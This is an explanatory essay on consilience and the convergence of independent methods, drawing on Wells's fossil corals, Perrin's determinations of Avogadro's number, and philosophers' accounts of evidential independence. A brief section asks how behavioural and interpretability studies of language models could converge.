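# When agreement between independent methods confirms a theory, and what it shows about AI systems

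## What consilience is

Consilience occurs when a theory devised to explain one class of facts also explains a different class. The English philosopher William Whewell introduced the term in the nineteenth century, from Latin words for "jumping together", and treated consilience as a test of truth. Many writers now use the word more loosely, for any case in which separate lines of evidence lead to one conclusion. Scientists generally trust such a conclusion more, but whether they should depends on how the lines of evidence are related, and philosophers have debated the conditions since Whewell's day. The question also applies to AI systems, because researchers study both their behavior and their internal workings.

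### Counting days on fossil corals

In 1963 the palaeontologist John Wells counted ridges on fossil corals and got roughly the number that astronomy predicted. Astronomers argue that friction in the tides raised by the Moon slows the Earth's spin, which makes the days longer. The time the Earth takes to go round the Sun stays the same, so a year in the remote past held more days than it does now. In *Coral Growth and Geochronometry*, Wells (1963) took the day to lengthen by about 2 seconds every 100,000 years. Over 380 million years, roughly the age of his best corals, that adds up to 7,600 seconds, a little more than two hours. The day would then have lasted about 21.9 hours, and a year of 8,766 hours would have held about 400 of them.

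Corals build their outer wall in fine ridges, and many also show coarser bands. Wells interpreted each ridge as a day's growth and each band as a year's, so the number of ridges per band gave the number of days in the year. He usually counted about 400 on Middle Devonian corals from New York and Ontario, with extremes of 385 and 410. Two younger fossils, from the Pennsylvanian period, gave 390 and 385, which is consistent with the number of days per year falling over time. The ages of the rocks came from a separate method, based on the decay of radioactive elements. A large mistake in the radioactive dates, the tidal rate or the reading of the ridges should have prevented the results from matching, unless a second mistake cancelled it.

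Wells was cautious about this. Nobody had checked in the field that living corals add one ridge a day. His indirect check, on one or two living corals whose yearly growth was fairly well known, gave about 360 ridges a year for the West Indian species *Manicina areolata*. He called his result a "weak anthozoan prop" (anthozoans are the class of animals that includes corals) and said that it did not prove either the astronomers or the geophysicists right. Later retellings sometimes make a firmer claim than he did. For example, Crowley (2023) writes in *John W. Wells & Coral Geochronometry* that Wells knew from his work on Pacific corals that the lines were daily.

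The astronomical side has also become more complicated. Stephenson, Morrison and Hohenkerk (2016), in *Measurement of the Earth's rotation*, used eclipse records going back to 720 BC and found that the day lengthens by 1.8 milliseconds a century, where tidal friction alone would give 2.3. Wells's figure is 2. *Geological evidence reveals a staircase pattern in Earth's rotational deceleration evolution*, a study of cyclic layers in sediment, concludes that the slowdown happened in steps between 650 and 280 million years ago, a span that includes all of Wells's fossils. The steady rate behind the figure of 400 was therefore a simplification, and the match was probably so close partly by luck. The broader finding, that the Devonian year had more days than ours, does not depend on a steady rate.

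### Whewell's tests of a hypothesis

Whewell (1794–1866) was a Cambridge polymath who won a Royal Society medal for his research on tides and invented the word "scientist". He thought that discovery begins when someone brings a new idea to known facts. For example, Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars, and Johannes Kepler later saw that they lay on an ellipse. The hypothesis then has to pass tests. Coko (2023), in *Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century*, counts four in Whewell's writings, in increasing order of severity: fit with the known facts, prediction of new ones, consilience, and growing simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* lists only prediction, consilience and coherence (its name for growing simplicity), perhaps because nobody would propose a hypothesis that didn't fit the known facts.

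Even fit can be hard to achieve if the scientist is honest about it. Whewell (1858) recounts in *Novum organon renovatum* that Kepler worked through nineteen hypotheses about Mars before he reached the ellipse. Newton's early idea that gravity holds the Moon in its orbit required the Moon to fall sixteen feet from a straight path in a given time. His first calculation gave thirteen, and he put the idea aside.

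Prediction, in Whewell's sense, concerns new facts of the same kind as those a hypothesis already explains. He thought successful prediction showed that a hypothesis was true at least in large part, but he knew it could still be far wrong. For example, the ancient theory of epicycles, in which planets move on circles whose centers move on other circles around the Earth, correctly predicted eclipses for centuries.

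Consilience also requires that the new facts be of a different kind from those the hypothesis was made for, and that the hypothesis cover them without adjustment. Whewell's main example is Newtonian gravitation. Kepler's third law is that the square of the time T a planet takes to orbit the Sun is proportional to the cube of its distance r from the Sun. A body moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². If T² is proportional to r³, this acceleration is proportional to r/r³, or 1/r². So the third law points to a force from the Sun that weakens with the square of the distance. Nobody before Newton had seen a connection among Kepler's three laws, but the same force also yields the other two: planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, and the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

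Whewell was even more impressed by the precession of the equinoxes. The Earth's axis traces a circle about every 26,000 years, which shifts the equinoxes against the background of the stars. Astronomers had inferred universal gravitation from a seemingly unrelated phenomenon, the way the planets and the Moon disturb one another's motions, and the theory also explained precession. The Earth bulges at the equator, and the Sun and Moon pull harder on the near side of the bulge than on the far side, which twists the axis. "No accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence," Whewell wrote of such cases. He compared them to two people who decipher different coded messages and separately arrive at the same key.

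A consilient theory becomes simpler over time as it explains more facts. Newton's theory explained the tides and the shape of the Earth without new assumptions, by applying the same attraction to more pairs of bodies. Whewell contrasted this with the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning bodies gave off. That theory explained combustion well enough until chemists began to weigh things, and its defenders then had to assume that phlogiston had negative weight. In his account, the particle theory of light similarly needed a new assumption for nearly every new optical effect. He admitted that consilience and simplicity were "hardly different", since a theory that explains new facts unaided needs no extra assumptions.

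*The Resonant Tidal Evolution of the Earth-Moon Distance* (2022) presents a model of the Moon's slow retreat from the Earth that meets Whewell's condition about adjustment. The model was fitted to only two facts, the present rate at which tides dissipate energy and the age of the Moon, and deliberately not to any geological data. It agreed closely with an estimate of the Moon's distance based on the 2.46-billion-year-old Joffre iron formation, but less well with estimates from tidal layers in rocks of nearly the same age. Whewell might have called this a good prediction but not consilience, since the model and the rocks concern the same quantity.

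Whewell said he knew of no case in which consilience had favoured a hypothesis that later turned out false, a stronger claim than almost anyone would make now. John Stuart Mill disputed the inference from consilience to truth at the time, and Coko points out that Whewell's two favourite theories, Newton's gravitation and the wave theory of light, are not strictly true by present standards.

### Four uses of the word

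Whewell would not have counted much of what people now call consilience. *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* (Fisch, 1985) argues that his notion differs considerably from the one later writers have in mind. On Fisch's analysis, consilience requires concepts to change, which can happen in two ways. A lower-level law can change its meaning when the theory absorbs it, or the theory's own concepts can stretch to cover the new facts. Fisch calls only the second genuine consilience, and holds that it gives a theory extraordinarily high support. Whewell's history of optics contains what looks like an example of the second. To account for polarised light, physicists took the vibrations in a light wave to run across its path, and the altered idea then also gave them the law of double refraction, the splitting of a ray in certain crystals.

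People now most often use "consilience" to mean that several methods give the same answer to the same question. A clearer name for this is convergence, and a result is robust if it persists when the means of detecting it change. The corals are one case of convergence, and Jean Perrin's argument for atoms, which drew on many separate ways of counting molecules, is another. Geologists can also work out how fast the continents move from magnetic stripes on the sea floor, which give an average over a few million years, or measure the motion from space over about a decade. DeMets (1994) reports that the two sets of speeds differ by less than 2% on average, after a revision of the dates that geologists had assigned to the stripes. Convergence requires only that the methods agree, not that a theory explain a new kind of fact.

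The line between consilience and convergence is not always sharp, and Whewell did not always keep to it. Thomas Young got nearly the same wavelength of light from the fringes at the edges of shadows as from the colours of thin films, and Whewell counted this agreement in favour of the wave theory. Young had measured one quantity in two ways, but both calculations assume that light is a wave, so their agreement also supports the theory that explains both fringes and films.

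Replication is weaker than either because it repeats the same method and leaves that method's assumptions untested. In *Periodicity in Devonian coral growth*, Scrutton (1965) re-examined the ridges on Middle Devonian corals, found them grouped in bands of about thirty, and concluded that the year had 13 lunar months of 30½ days. That makes about 397 days, very close to Wells's figure. Scrutton added a link to the Moon, but he still counted each ridge as one day, as Wells did, so both figures fail if that assumption is wrong.

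The biologist Edward O. Wilson popularised the word in his book *Consilience* (1998), but he used it much more broadly, to mean the unity of all knowledge, with the arts and humanities resting on the natural sciences. Electronic Book Review's *Consilience Revisited* objects that Wilson reduces art to the expression of evolved emotions, and doubts that many artists or literary scholars will agree. Ruse says Wilson turned consilience from a norm about evidence into a "moral imperative", because Wilson hoped that a unified picture of nature would move people to preserve it. Whether or not Wilson's programme is right, a scientist cannot use it to judge how much the agreement of two methods supports a particular result.

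### Likelihood ratios

How strongly evidence supports a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't help to decide whether the claim is true, however striking it looks. Whewell came close to stating this principle when he wrote that a successful prediction is "nothing strange, if the theory be true", and "quite unaccountable" otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of Neptune, whose existence, position and mass astronomers worked out from Newton's theory before anyone had identified the planet.

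The likelihood ratio shows how far to change one's mind. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

This is Bayes' rule in its odds form. Suppose a cautious geologist in 1962 gives odds of 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, to the claim that the Middle Devonian year had about 400 days (the odds and probabilities here are invented). If the claim is true, she gives a ridge count near 400 a probability of only 60%, because ridges wear away and corals grow unevenly. If it is false, she gives such a count a 10% probability of turning up by accident. The likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6. Multiplying her original odds by 6 gives odds of 6 to 4, which is a probability of 6/(6 + 4), or 60%.

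Suppose a colleague counts the same corals again. He is counting the same ridges, so he will very probably find about 400 whether or not they are daily. Except as a check against miscounting, his result has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and hardly changes her odds. But if a method that has nothing to do with corals also gives 400, with a likelihood ratio of 6, the odds become 36 to 4, a probability of 90%. She can multiply the ratios only if the coral count does not change how likely the new method is to give 400 by mistake. Most of the difficulty in judging agreement is in deciding whether this condition holds.

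Fisch thinks Whewell's kind of consilience reveals shortcomings in standard Bayesian theories of confirmation. One difficulty is that Bayes' rule assumes a claim stays the same as evidence comes in, whereas in Fisch's cases the concepts shift as scientists apply the theory to new facts. The rule fits convergence much better, because there several methods address one fixed question.

### Language models, from outside and inside

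A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. It writes by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts using very large amounts of text. In a behavioural study, researchers choose inputs and observe the model's outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain those outputs from the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model distinguishes safety tests from ordinary use. One team might compare its answers in the two settings, while another looks for a difference in its internal activity. If both find a distinction, their results converge. There would be consilience in Whewell's sense only if an account of the model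 that one team devised to explain its answers alone also explained its internal activity, without adjustment.

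## Why agreement counts as evidence

People who trust a result because several methods lead to it are relying, usually without spelling it out, on an argument from coincidence. In full it runs:

1. Several methods give the same result.
2. If the result were false, they would probably not agree on it.
3. If the result is true, they probably would agree on it.
4. So their agreement supports the result.

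In *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, Coko compares the methods to witnesses who all tell the same story. We can safely believe them if they did not rely on one another's testimony and nobody coached or bribed them.

Premises 2 and 3 concern the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. Suppose, using invented figures, that the methods would agree with probability 0.9 if the result is true and 0.001 if it is false. The ratio is then 900. Halving the 0.9 would only halve the ratio, but raising the 0.001 to 0.1, perhaps because the methods share a fault, would cut it to 9. Because the probability of agreeing on a true result cannot exceed 1, the evidence is strong only when agreement on a false result would be very improbable. The strength of the evidence therefore depends almost entirely on premise 2, which most critics of the argument attack.

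Agreement is also stronger evidence when the methods could have given many different answers. Two methods with only two possible results will often agree by luck. Chance agreement is much less likely when each method returns a number that could have been almost anything, which is one reason philosophers so often discuss Jean Perrin's case for atoms.

### Thirteen ways to count molecules

At the start of the twentieth century, some scientists still doubted that atoms and molecules existed, because nobody could see them. The French physicist Perrin is widely credited with ending the dispute between 1908 and about 1913. His best-known evidence concerned Avogadro's number, N, which is the number of molecules in a gram-molecule of a substance (the amount whose mass in grams equals its molecular weight, such as 32 grams of oxygen). Perrin's *Atoms* (1916) collected thirteen determinations of N,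 some his own and some by other physicists.

The oldest of them used the viscosity of gases. When one layer of gas slides over another, each drags on the other. According to the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a swarm of moving molecules, this happens because molecules cross between the layers and carry their speed with them. James Clerk Maxwell calculated that the viscosity is about a third of the product of the gas's density, the average speed of its molecules and L, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. Physicists knew everything in this equation except L, which came out at about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre for oxygen. Molecules collide more often if they are larger or more numerous, so L is also related to their diameter D:

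πND² = v / (√2 L)

where v is the volume of a gram-molecule of the gas. This leaves two unknowns, N and D. A second equation came from van der Waals's correction to the gas laws, which gives the total volume of the molecules, πND³/6. Solving the two for argon gave N = 62 × 10²². The calculation assumes that molecules behave like spheres, and Perrin put its probable error at about 30%. He said that the kinetic theory did not carry complete conviction, because it involved so many hypotheses, but that his faith in it would grow if entirely independent routes led to the same values.

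Perrin's own route was to count grains of gamboge, a yellow plant resin, suspended in water. Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion scatters them. Perrin guessed that visible grains would obey the same law as molecules. If so, the numbers of grains n₀ and n at two levels a height H apart satisfy

ln(n₀/n) = NmgH / RT

where m is the mass of a grain less the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T the temperature. He could measure everything here but N. He spent months separating grains of equal size in a centrifuge, then counted them through a microscope. In one series, counts at four equally spaced levels were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12, close to the steady geometric decline that the law requires. His best series, of 17,000 grains, gave N = 68.2 × 10²². He and his colleagues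 also varied the size of the grains, the resin, the liquid and the temperature. In one mixture of glycerine and water the grains were lighter than the liquid and gathered at the top. N always came out between 65 and 72 × 10²².

Radium gave another value for N. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger had counted the alpha particles it emits from the jerks of an electrometer needle, and calculated that a gram of radium gives off 34 billion a second. Each alpha particle becomes an atom of helium. Other measurements showed that a gram of radium by itself produces 39 cubic millimetres of helium in a year, so that volume holds about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ atoms. A gram-molecule of any gas fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, about 574,000 times as much, so N is about 62 × 10²². This calculation assumes that the experimenters counted the particles correctly, that they collected all the helium, and that equal volumes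 of gas contain equal numbers of molecules (Avogadro's hypothesis). It does not depend on why gases are viscous or how grains settle in water.

Perrin's final table, in units of 10²², reads:

| Phenomenon | N |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Brownian motion: heights of grains | 68.3 |
| Brownian motion: displacements | 68.8 |
| Brownian motion: rotations | 65 |
| Brownian motion: diffusion | 69 |
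| Cloudiness of fluids near the critical point | 75 |
| Blue of the sky | 60 (?) |
| Light from hot bodies | 64 |
| Charged droplets in a gas | 68 |
| Radioactivity: charge | 62.5 |
| Radioactivity: helium produced | 64 |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 71 |
| Radioactivity: energy | 60 |

He concluded that the existence of molecules had "a probability bordering on certainty". The mean of his thirteen values for N is 66, and the modern value is 60.2, so the methods agreed much better on the order of magnitude than on the exact value.

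Even so, the agreement would be extraordinary if the numbers were unrelated. Suppose each method could have returned a value anywhere across ten powers of ten, with every power equally likely. Each would then have about a 2% chance of landing within 25% of the first method's value. The chance of all twelve others doing so is 0.02¹², or about 4 × 10⁻²¹. The range is invented, and multiplying the chances is valid only if the methods' errors are independent. But Perrin made a similar point about the grains alone. Before he looked, nobody could have ruled out that they would all sink to the bottom, making N infinitely large, or spread out evenly, making it infinitely small.

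The other two premises are easier to defend, though neither can be taken for granted. Whether the methods agree depends partly on which results are included. Perrin discounted Erich Regener's measurement of the elementary electric charge, 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, because recoiling atoms might have added to the charge. Regener's figure is almost exactly the modern value. It implies an N of about 60, which would have fitted the table, so Perrin did not create the agreement by leaving it out. As for premise 3, methods can disagree even if molecules are real. The viscosity calculation gave 40 for oxygen, 45 for nitrogen and 50 for carbon monoxide, three gases whose molecules have two atoms each and are certainly not spheres.

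### Common causes and different microscopes

The philosopher Wesley Salmon interpreted Perrin's reasoning as an inference to a common cause. Suppose two people fall ill on the same night after eating at the same restaurant. Each has a 1% chance of falling ill if the food is good and a 50% chance if it is bad, which happens one night in fifty. The chance that the food is bad and both fall ill is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.005. The chance that the food is good and both fall ill is 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0001. So if both are ill, there is about a 98% chance that the food was bad. The calculation assumes that once we know whether the food was bad, learning that one person fell ill doesn't change the probability that the other did.

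In Perrin's case, the matching numbers correspond to the illnesses and the molecular structure of matter corresponds to the bad food. The comparison is a little strained, because the diners shared one meal, whereas the molecules that jostled Perrin's grains had no effect on the radium used in other experiments. The experiments involved the same kind of structure, so "common explanation" might be a better term.

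Ian Hacking used a similar argument in the early 1980s to explain why scientists can believe what they see through a microscope. Electron microscopes show small dark dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. To check that the microscope isn't producing the dots itself, biologists can place the specimen on a tiny labelled grid and look at it again with a fluorescence microscope. They find dots in the same places on the grid. The electron microscope forms its image from electrons that pass through the specimen, while the fluorescence microscope uses light that the specimen absorbs and re-emits. Hacking thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if two such different processes produced the same false pattern. As with Perrin's number, the agreement is good evidence because there were many other possible results: the dots could have been arranged in a great many ways.

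Two microscopes can agree on a false result if something went wrong before either was used. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* groups Hacking's microscopes and Perrin's thirteen measurements with the case of the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure seen in early electron micrographs of bacteria. Biologists concluded that mesosomes were artefacts after finding that their presence depended on how the sample was prepared.

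### Mill's objection and the ether

Mill attacked premise 2 in his dispute with Whewell and, as Coko recounts, did so using Whewell's own comparison with coded messages. If someone had contrived an inscription to have a double meaning, a wrong reading that fitted all the visible letters would very probably fit the hidden ones too. Similarly, a false hypothesis that fits the known facts may go on to fit new ones, and its success does not show that no rival would fit equally well. Mill added that our inability to conceive of such a coincidence has more to do with our habits of mind than with what is possible.

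Whewell cited the history of science to support his confidence in consilience, but Coko suspects that this confidence had a deeper source in theology. Whewell believed that God had made the world according to certain ideas and had planted the same ideas in human minds. It would be odd for such a God to let a wrong idea fit two separate classes of facts. Readers who do not share this belief lack this reason to trust consilience, and one of Whewell's favourite examples turned out to be wrong.

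The wave theory of light, as Whewell knew it, held that light is a vibration in the ether, an invisible medium that fills space. Early in the twentieth century, physicists abandoned the ether but kept the waves, understood as changes in electric and magnetic fields that need no medium. Mill had anticipated something like this in *A System of Logic* (1843). He wrote that even twenty successful predictions would not prove that the ether was real. At most, they would show that light obeys some of the same laws as vibrations in an elastic fluid.

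This seems right about the ether, but it concedes less to the sceptic than it appears to. The wave theory succeeded with so many kinds of fact because light does have wavelengths and does vibrate at right angles to its path. The successes supported those claims, and Whewell's mistake was to think they also supported the ether.

Perrin's numbers are also harder to reinterpret than an inscription. Perrin pointed out that eliminating N from his thirteen equations leaves twelve that contain only observable quantities. With one of them, a physicist can measure the yellow light from a furnace of molten iron and predict how fast tiny spheres will spread through water. A critic who rejects molecules has to explain all twelve connections some other way or accept them as brute facts.

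### Measuring within a theory

van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, accepts the measurements but denies that their real significance was to prove that molecules exist. He compares them to the use of Atwood's machine, in which two masses M and m hang from a string over a pulley. Their acceleration is proportional to (M − m)/(M + m), so a physicist who times their fall can work out the ratio M/m. But this counts as measuring mass only for someone who already accepts Newton's laws. A follower of Descartes, who did not, could say that the physicist had measured only lengths and times. In the same way, Perrin's counts of grains yield a number of molecules only if one assumes that there are molecules and that the grains behave like them.

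On van Fraassen's account, scientists make two demands of a theory. They must be able to determine each of its important quantities by measurement, using the theory itself where necessary, and different ways of determining a quantity must give the same value. Van Fraassen calls meeting these demands "empirical grounding". The kinetic theory had long lacked it, and Perrin completed the work of providing it.

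A theory can fail a test that presupposes it, so such a test is not necessarily circular. Van Fraassen, following Clark Glymour, requires that some other possible outcome of the same measurements would have counted against the theory. Take the gas law PV = RT, where R is an unknown constant. If the pressure P is 2, the volume V is 3 and the temperature T is 30, then R must be 0.2. A second reading of P = 3, V = 1 and T = 15 also gives 0.2. Had the second temperature been 11, R would have been 0.27, and no single value would have fitted both readings. The kinetic theory failed a test of this kind. If molecules were smooth, rigid spheres, the heat needed to warm a gas at constant pressure should be 1.67 times the heat needed at constant volume. Experiments gave 1.4, and Maxwell said in 1860 that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis".

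Van Fraassen is right that Perrin took a great deal for granted. In his Nobel lecture, *Jean Baptiste Perrin*, Perrin says that his research is based on Avogadro's hypothesis. But the thirteen methods did not all rely on the same assumptions. Coko describes their theoretical assumptions as independent of one another, and thinks this gave the argument much of its force. If the assumptions about viscosity, settling grains and radium were all badly wrong, we would have no reason to expect the methods to give nearly the same number.

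Van Fraassen allows that one can also take the results as evidence that molecules are real, though he finds this a strange way to interpret them. Experiments cannot settle all of this disagreement. "There are molecules" and "everything observable happens as if there were molecules" give the same probability to every possible measurement result, so the likelihood ratio between them is always 1. Perrin's evidence favours both claims over the view that his thirteen numbers were unrelated. Whether to go further and believe that molecules exist depends on how much one should believe in general.

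### One good method or many

In *Seeing Things*, Robert Hudson denies that Perrin argued from agreement. He thinks Perrin had one very reliable method, counting grains at different heights, and used it to check the accuracy of the others. *Atoms* gives this view some support, since Perrin wrote there that the grains made physicists "really able to weigh the atoms", while gas viscosity gave only a rough estimate. Hudson's view also fits a good deal of laboratory practice, because a poor method that would have given the same answer whether or not it was right adds almost nothing to a good one.

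The difficulty is explaining how Perrin knew that his method was reliable. It depended on the guess that visible grains obey the gas laws, and he treated the match with the figure from viscosity as decisive confirmation. He also relied on agreement for the details. He measured the resin's density in three ways and got 1.1942, 1.194 and 1.195. He measured the grains' radius in three ways too, one of which used Stokes's law, which relates the size of a falling sphere to its speed. A colleague had doubted that the law applied to grains that were constantly being jostled, and Perrin responded by showing that the three radii agreed. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Hudson's book, *Seeing Things*, similarly doubts that his "reliable process reasoning" really competes with reasoning from agreement.

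Later measurements of N count against relying on the best method alone. Perrin's careful value of 68.2, from the height method, was about 13% too high. The viscosity figure of 62, which he thought might be out by 30%, was within 3% of the modern value. That closeness was partly luck, but Perrin could not tell from the height method alone how far off its result was.

### The claim the methods share

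Chen and Hricko argue in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality* that Perrin's work justified belief in atoms and molecules only in a minimal sense, as discrete particles too small to see. In their view, he confirmed this and Avogadro's hypothesis by finding how many particles there are in a fixed amount of a substance, but he did not confirm the kinetic theory or Einstein's theory of Brownian motion, because he used them as tools to get the number. He arguably used Avogadro's hypothesis as a tool too, but perhaps it differs because it implies that there is a single number to find, so thirteen conflicting values would have counted heavily against it.

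We can use likelihood ratios to decide which parts of a theory an agreement supports. For each part, we ask how probable the agreement would be if that part were false and the rest were true. If matter were not made of countable particles, the match among Perrin's numbers would be very improbable, so the match strongly supports the claim that matter is made of them. If molecules existed but were not hard spheres, most of the thirteen methods would still give roughly the same number, so the match is almost no evidence about their hardness or shape. Perrin accepted this limit. On the last pages of *Atoms* he wrote that atoms were no longer the eternal, indivisible things of the original theory, and that physicists were beginning to find "a vast host of new worlds" inside them. Likewise, Hacking's microscopes show that platelets contain dense bodies, but biologists need other experiments to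 find out what the dense bodies do.

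## What makes methods independent

The argument from coincidence works only if the methods would be unlikely to agree on a false result, and the usual reason for thinking so is that they are independent. Most philosophers' definitions of independence concern probabilities, while others concern the materials or theories the methods use. Schupbach argues that none of the standard probabilistic definitions fits what scientists do when they vary a method to check a result. His main example is Brownian motion, where experimenters made a long series of small changes to one simple set-up.

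### Brown's pollen

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown suspended pollen granules of the wildflower *Clarkia pulchella* in water and saw them moving under his microscope. He satisfied himself that currents and evaporation were not the cause. The granules were unusually large and cylindrical, so he guessed that the motion was unique to that plant, but pollen from other plants moved too. He also considered whether a sexual drive in pollen or a vital force in living matter caused the motion. Then he tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved as well.

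Over the following decades, physicists changed the liquid, the container, the lighting and the way of suspending the particles, but the particles kept moving. Their motion did vary with their size and the liquid's temperature. Perrin concluded that movements within the liquid caused this motion, as Einstein's molecular explanation of 1905 implied, and ruled out causes in the particles or outside the liquid.

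Perrin cited these trials as varied evidence, though a trial with pollen in water and one with mineral dust in water have nearly everything in common except the particles. A good definition of independence, or of variety, has to explain why the second trial was still worth doing.

### Definitions based on probability

Let R₁ be the statement that one method detects the result, and R₂ the statement that another does. P(R₂) is the probability of R₂, and P(R₂ | R₁) is its probability once we know R₁. The simplest definition is unconditional probabilistic independence:

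P(R₁ & R₂) = P(R₁) × P(R₂)

On one definition, two methods are independent if the result of one gives us no information about the result of the other. Schupbach's test case is dust in water and in ethanol. Anyone who has seen dust jitter in water will think it more likely to jitter in ethanol, so the two trials are not independent by this definition.

Even ideal instruments do not give statistically independent readings. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and each of two unrelated instruments gives a positive reading 90% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Before any readings are taken, the second instrument has a 50% chance of giving a positive one. After a positive reading from the first, the claim is 90% likely to be true, so the second instrument's chance of a positive reading rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The readings are correlated because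 both depend on whether the claim is true, even though neither instrument influences the other.

The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed reliability independence, which concerns failures instead of results. If F₁ and F₂ are the statements that each method has misled us, it requires that

P(F₂ | F₁) = P(F₂)

If n methods each fail with probability p, and their failures are independent, they all fail with probability pⁿ. For three methods that each fail 10% of the time, that is one in a thousand. As Wimsatt argued, adding methods therefore always increases reliability. But the probability that an agreed result is false also depends on how plausible the result was beforehand, so it can differ from one in a thousand. If each method is right 90% of the time whether the claim is true or false, three positive results have a likelihood ratio of 0.9³/0.1³, or 729. A claim that started at odds of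 1 to 1,000 would still be more likely false than true.

Brown's trials are not reliability independent either. If something in the water or the way he suspended the particles misled him in the pollen trial, it probably misled him in the mineral trial too.

A third definition says that the results are independent once we know whether the hypothesis H is true:

P(R₁ & R₂ | H) = P(R₁ | H) × P(R₂ | H)

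P(R₁ & R₂ | not-H) = P(R₁ | not-H) × P(R₂ | not-H)

Philosophers then say that H "screens off" one result from the other. The two unrelated instruments satisfy this definition, as do the two diners in the restaurant example. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) shows that this definition lets us multiply likelihood ratios, as the geologist did with her coral count. So if each result supports H, both together support it more strongly than either does alone.

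Branden Fitelson's confirmational independence is closely related. If c(H, R₁) measures how much R₁ supports H, it requires that

c(H, R₁ | R₂) = c(H, R₁)

and the same with R₁ and R₂ exchanged. In other words, each result adds as much support whether or not we already have the other. Fitelson suggested that screening-off is enough to secure this, and Elisabeth Lloyd has used his definition to defend agreement among climate models.

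Trials with different pollens are not independent under either definition. If movements in the liquid are not the cause, something in pollen may be, and then seeing one pollen move makes it more likely that others will. So the trials are not independent given not-H. Once Brown had seen several pollens move, one more would have added very little support for movements in the liquid as the cause.

Schupbach argues that requiring only partial independence would not help, because Brown's trials do not come close to independence in any of these senses. He adds that making them less alike would not obviously have improved them. Changing one thing at a time has an advantage. If mineral dust had stayed still where pollen moved, Brown would have known that the difference lay in the particles.

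### Different materials and theories

Many philosophers have used a less formal notion of independence. Salmon stressed how many different substances Perrin's methods involved, and Hacking thought his two microscopes relied on unrelated physics. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence, meaning that the lines of evidence depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. They argue that two lines of evidence that are independent in this sense don't always support a hypothesis better than one.

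Two results that each support a hypothesis can together count against it. Suppose two drugs each help patients with a certain disease but are dangerous in combination. A positive blood test for one drug or a positive urine test for the other would, by itself, raise the probability that a patient recovers. Both together lower it, even though the tests use different samples and different chemistry. Screening-off rules out cases like this because it makes the combined likelihood ratio equal to the product of the two separate ratios, and the product of two ratios above 1 is always larger than either.

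Methods don't have to differ in everything to be independent. Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two real methods rely on completely separate background theories, and they think only controversial shared assumptions matter. If two microscopes both depend on the wave theory of light, that doesn't weaken the evidence from their agreement, because nobody seriously thinks that part of optics is wrong. But if a shared assumption has a real chance of being false, it might be what produced the agreement.

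### Removing a rival explanation

Schupbach bases his own account on how Brown's trials eliminated rival explanations. When *Clarkia* pollen moved, its peculiar shape might have been the cause. Other pollens moved too, which eliminated that explanation but not a sexual drive in pollen. The movement of other organic materials eliminated the sexual drive but not a vital force, which was eliminated when minerals also moved. A new trial discriminates between two explanations when one leads us to expect the result and the other leads us to expect its absence. On this account, methods are varied in the right way if we can order them so that each one discriminates between H and some rival that the earlier ones had not eliminated.

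He states five conditions for a successful step:

1. *Past detections*. Earlier methods have already detected the result. Call their combined findings E.
2. *Success*. Both H and a rival, H′, explain E.
3. *Competition*. H and H′ cannot both be true, or else H no longer helps to explain E once we accept H′.
4. *Discrimination*. Given E, H strongly explains why a new method would detect the result, and H′ strongly explains why it would not.
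5. *New detection*. The new method does detect the result.

To make "explains" precise, he uses a measure of how powerfully a hypothesis h explains a finding e:

ε(e, h) = [P(h | e) − P(h | not-e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not-e)]

The measure runs from −1 to 1 and is above 0 when h makes e more probable. Success requires the measure to be above 0 for both H and H′. Discrimination requires it to be close to 1 for H and the new detection, and also for H′ and the absence of that detection. The new detection therefore has a probability near 1 if H is true and near 0 if H′ is true.

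The following table applies this to Brown's trials. The starting probabilities are invented, and each explanation either makes the motion certain or rules it out.

| Cause of the motion | *Clarkia* pollen moves | Other pollens move | Other organic matter moves | Minerals move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of *Clarkia* pollen | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Something in all pollen | 20% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
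| Vital force in organic matter | 20% | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| Something in the set-up | 10% | 17% | 25% | 50% |
| Movements within the liquid | 10% | 17% | 25% | 50% |

Each powder tested raises the probability of movements within the liquid, even though the trials are very similar. But that probability rises no higher than 50%, because testing more powders could not distinguish those movements from an effect of, say, the lighting. So it mattered that later experimenters changed the lighting and the container.

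The table also shows that the trials fail the screening-off test because "Not-H" combines four explanations, and each trial changes which of them is likely. Once we list the explanations separately, the trials are independent given any one of them. Listing them is easy for pollen and dust, but much harder when nobody knows what the rival explanations are.

Schupbach proves that if H and H′ exclude each other, a step that meets his conditions must raise the probability of H, but he does not prove that it rises by much. If the rival H′ has probability r just before the new trial, the probability of H goes up by a factor of at least about 1/(1 − r). Eliminating a rival with a probability of 50% doubles the probability of H, while eliminating one with a probability of 1% hardly changes it.

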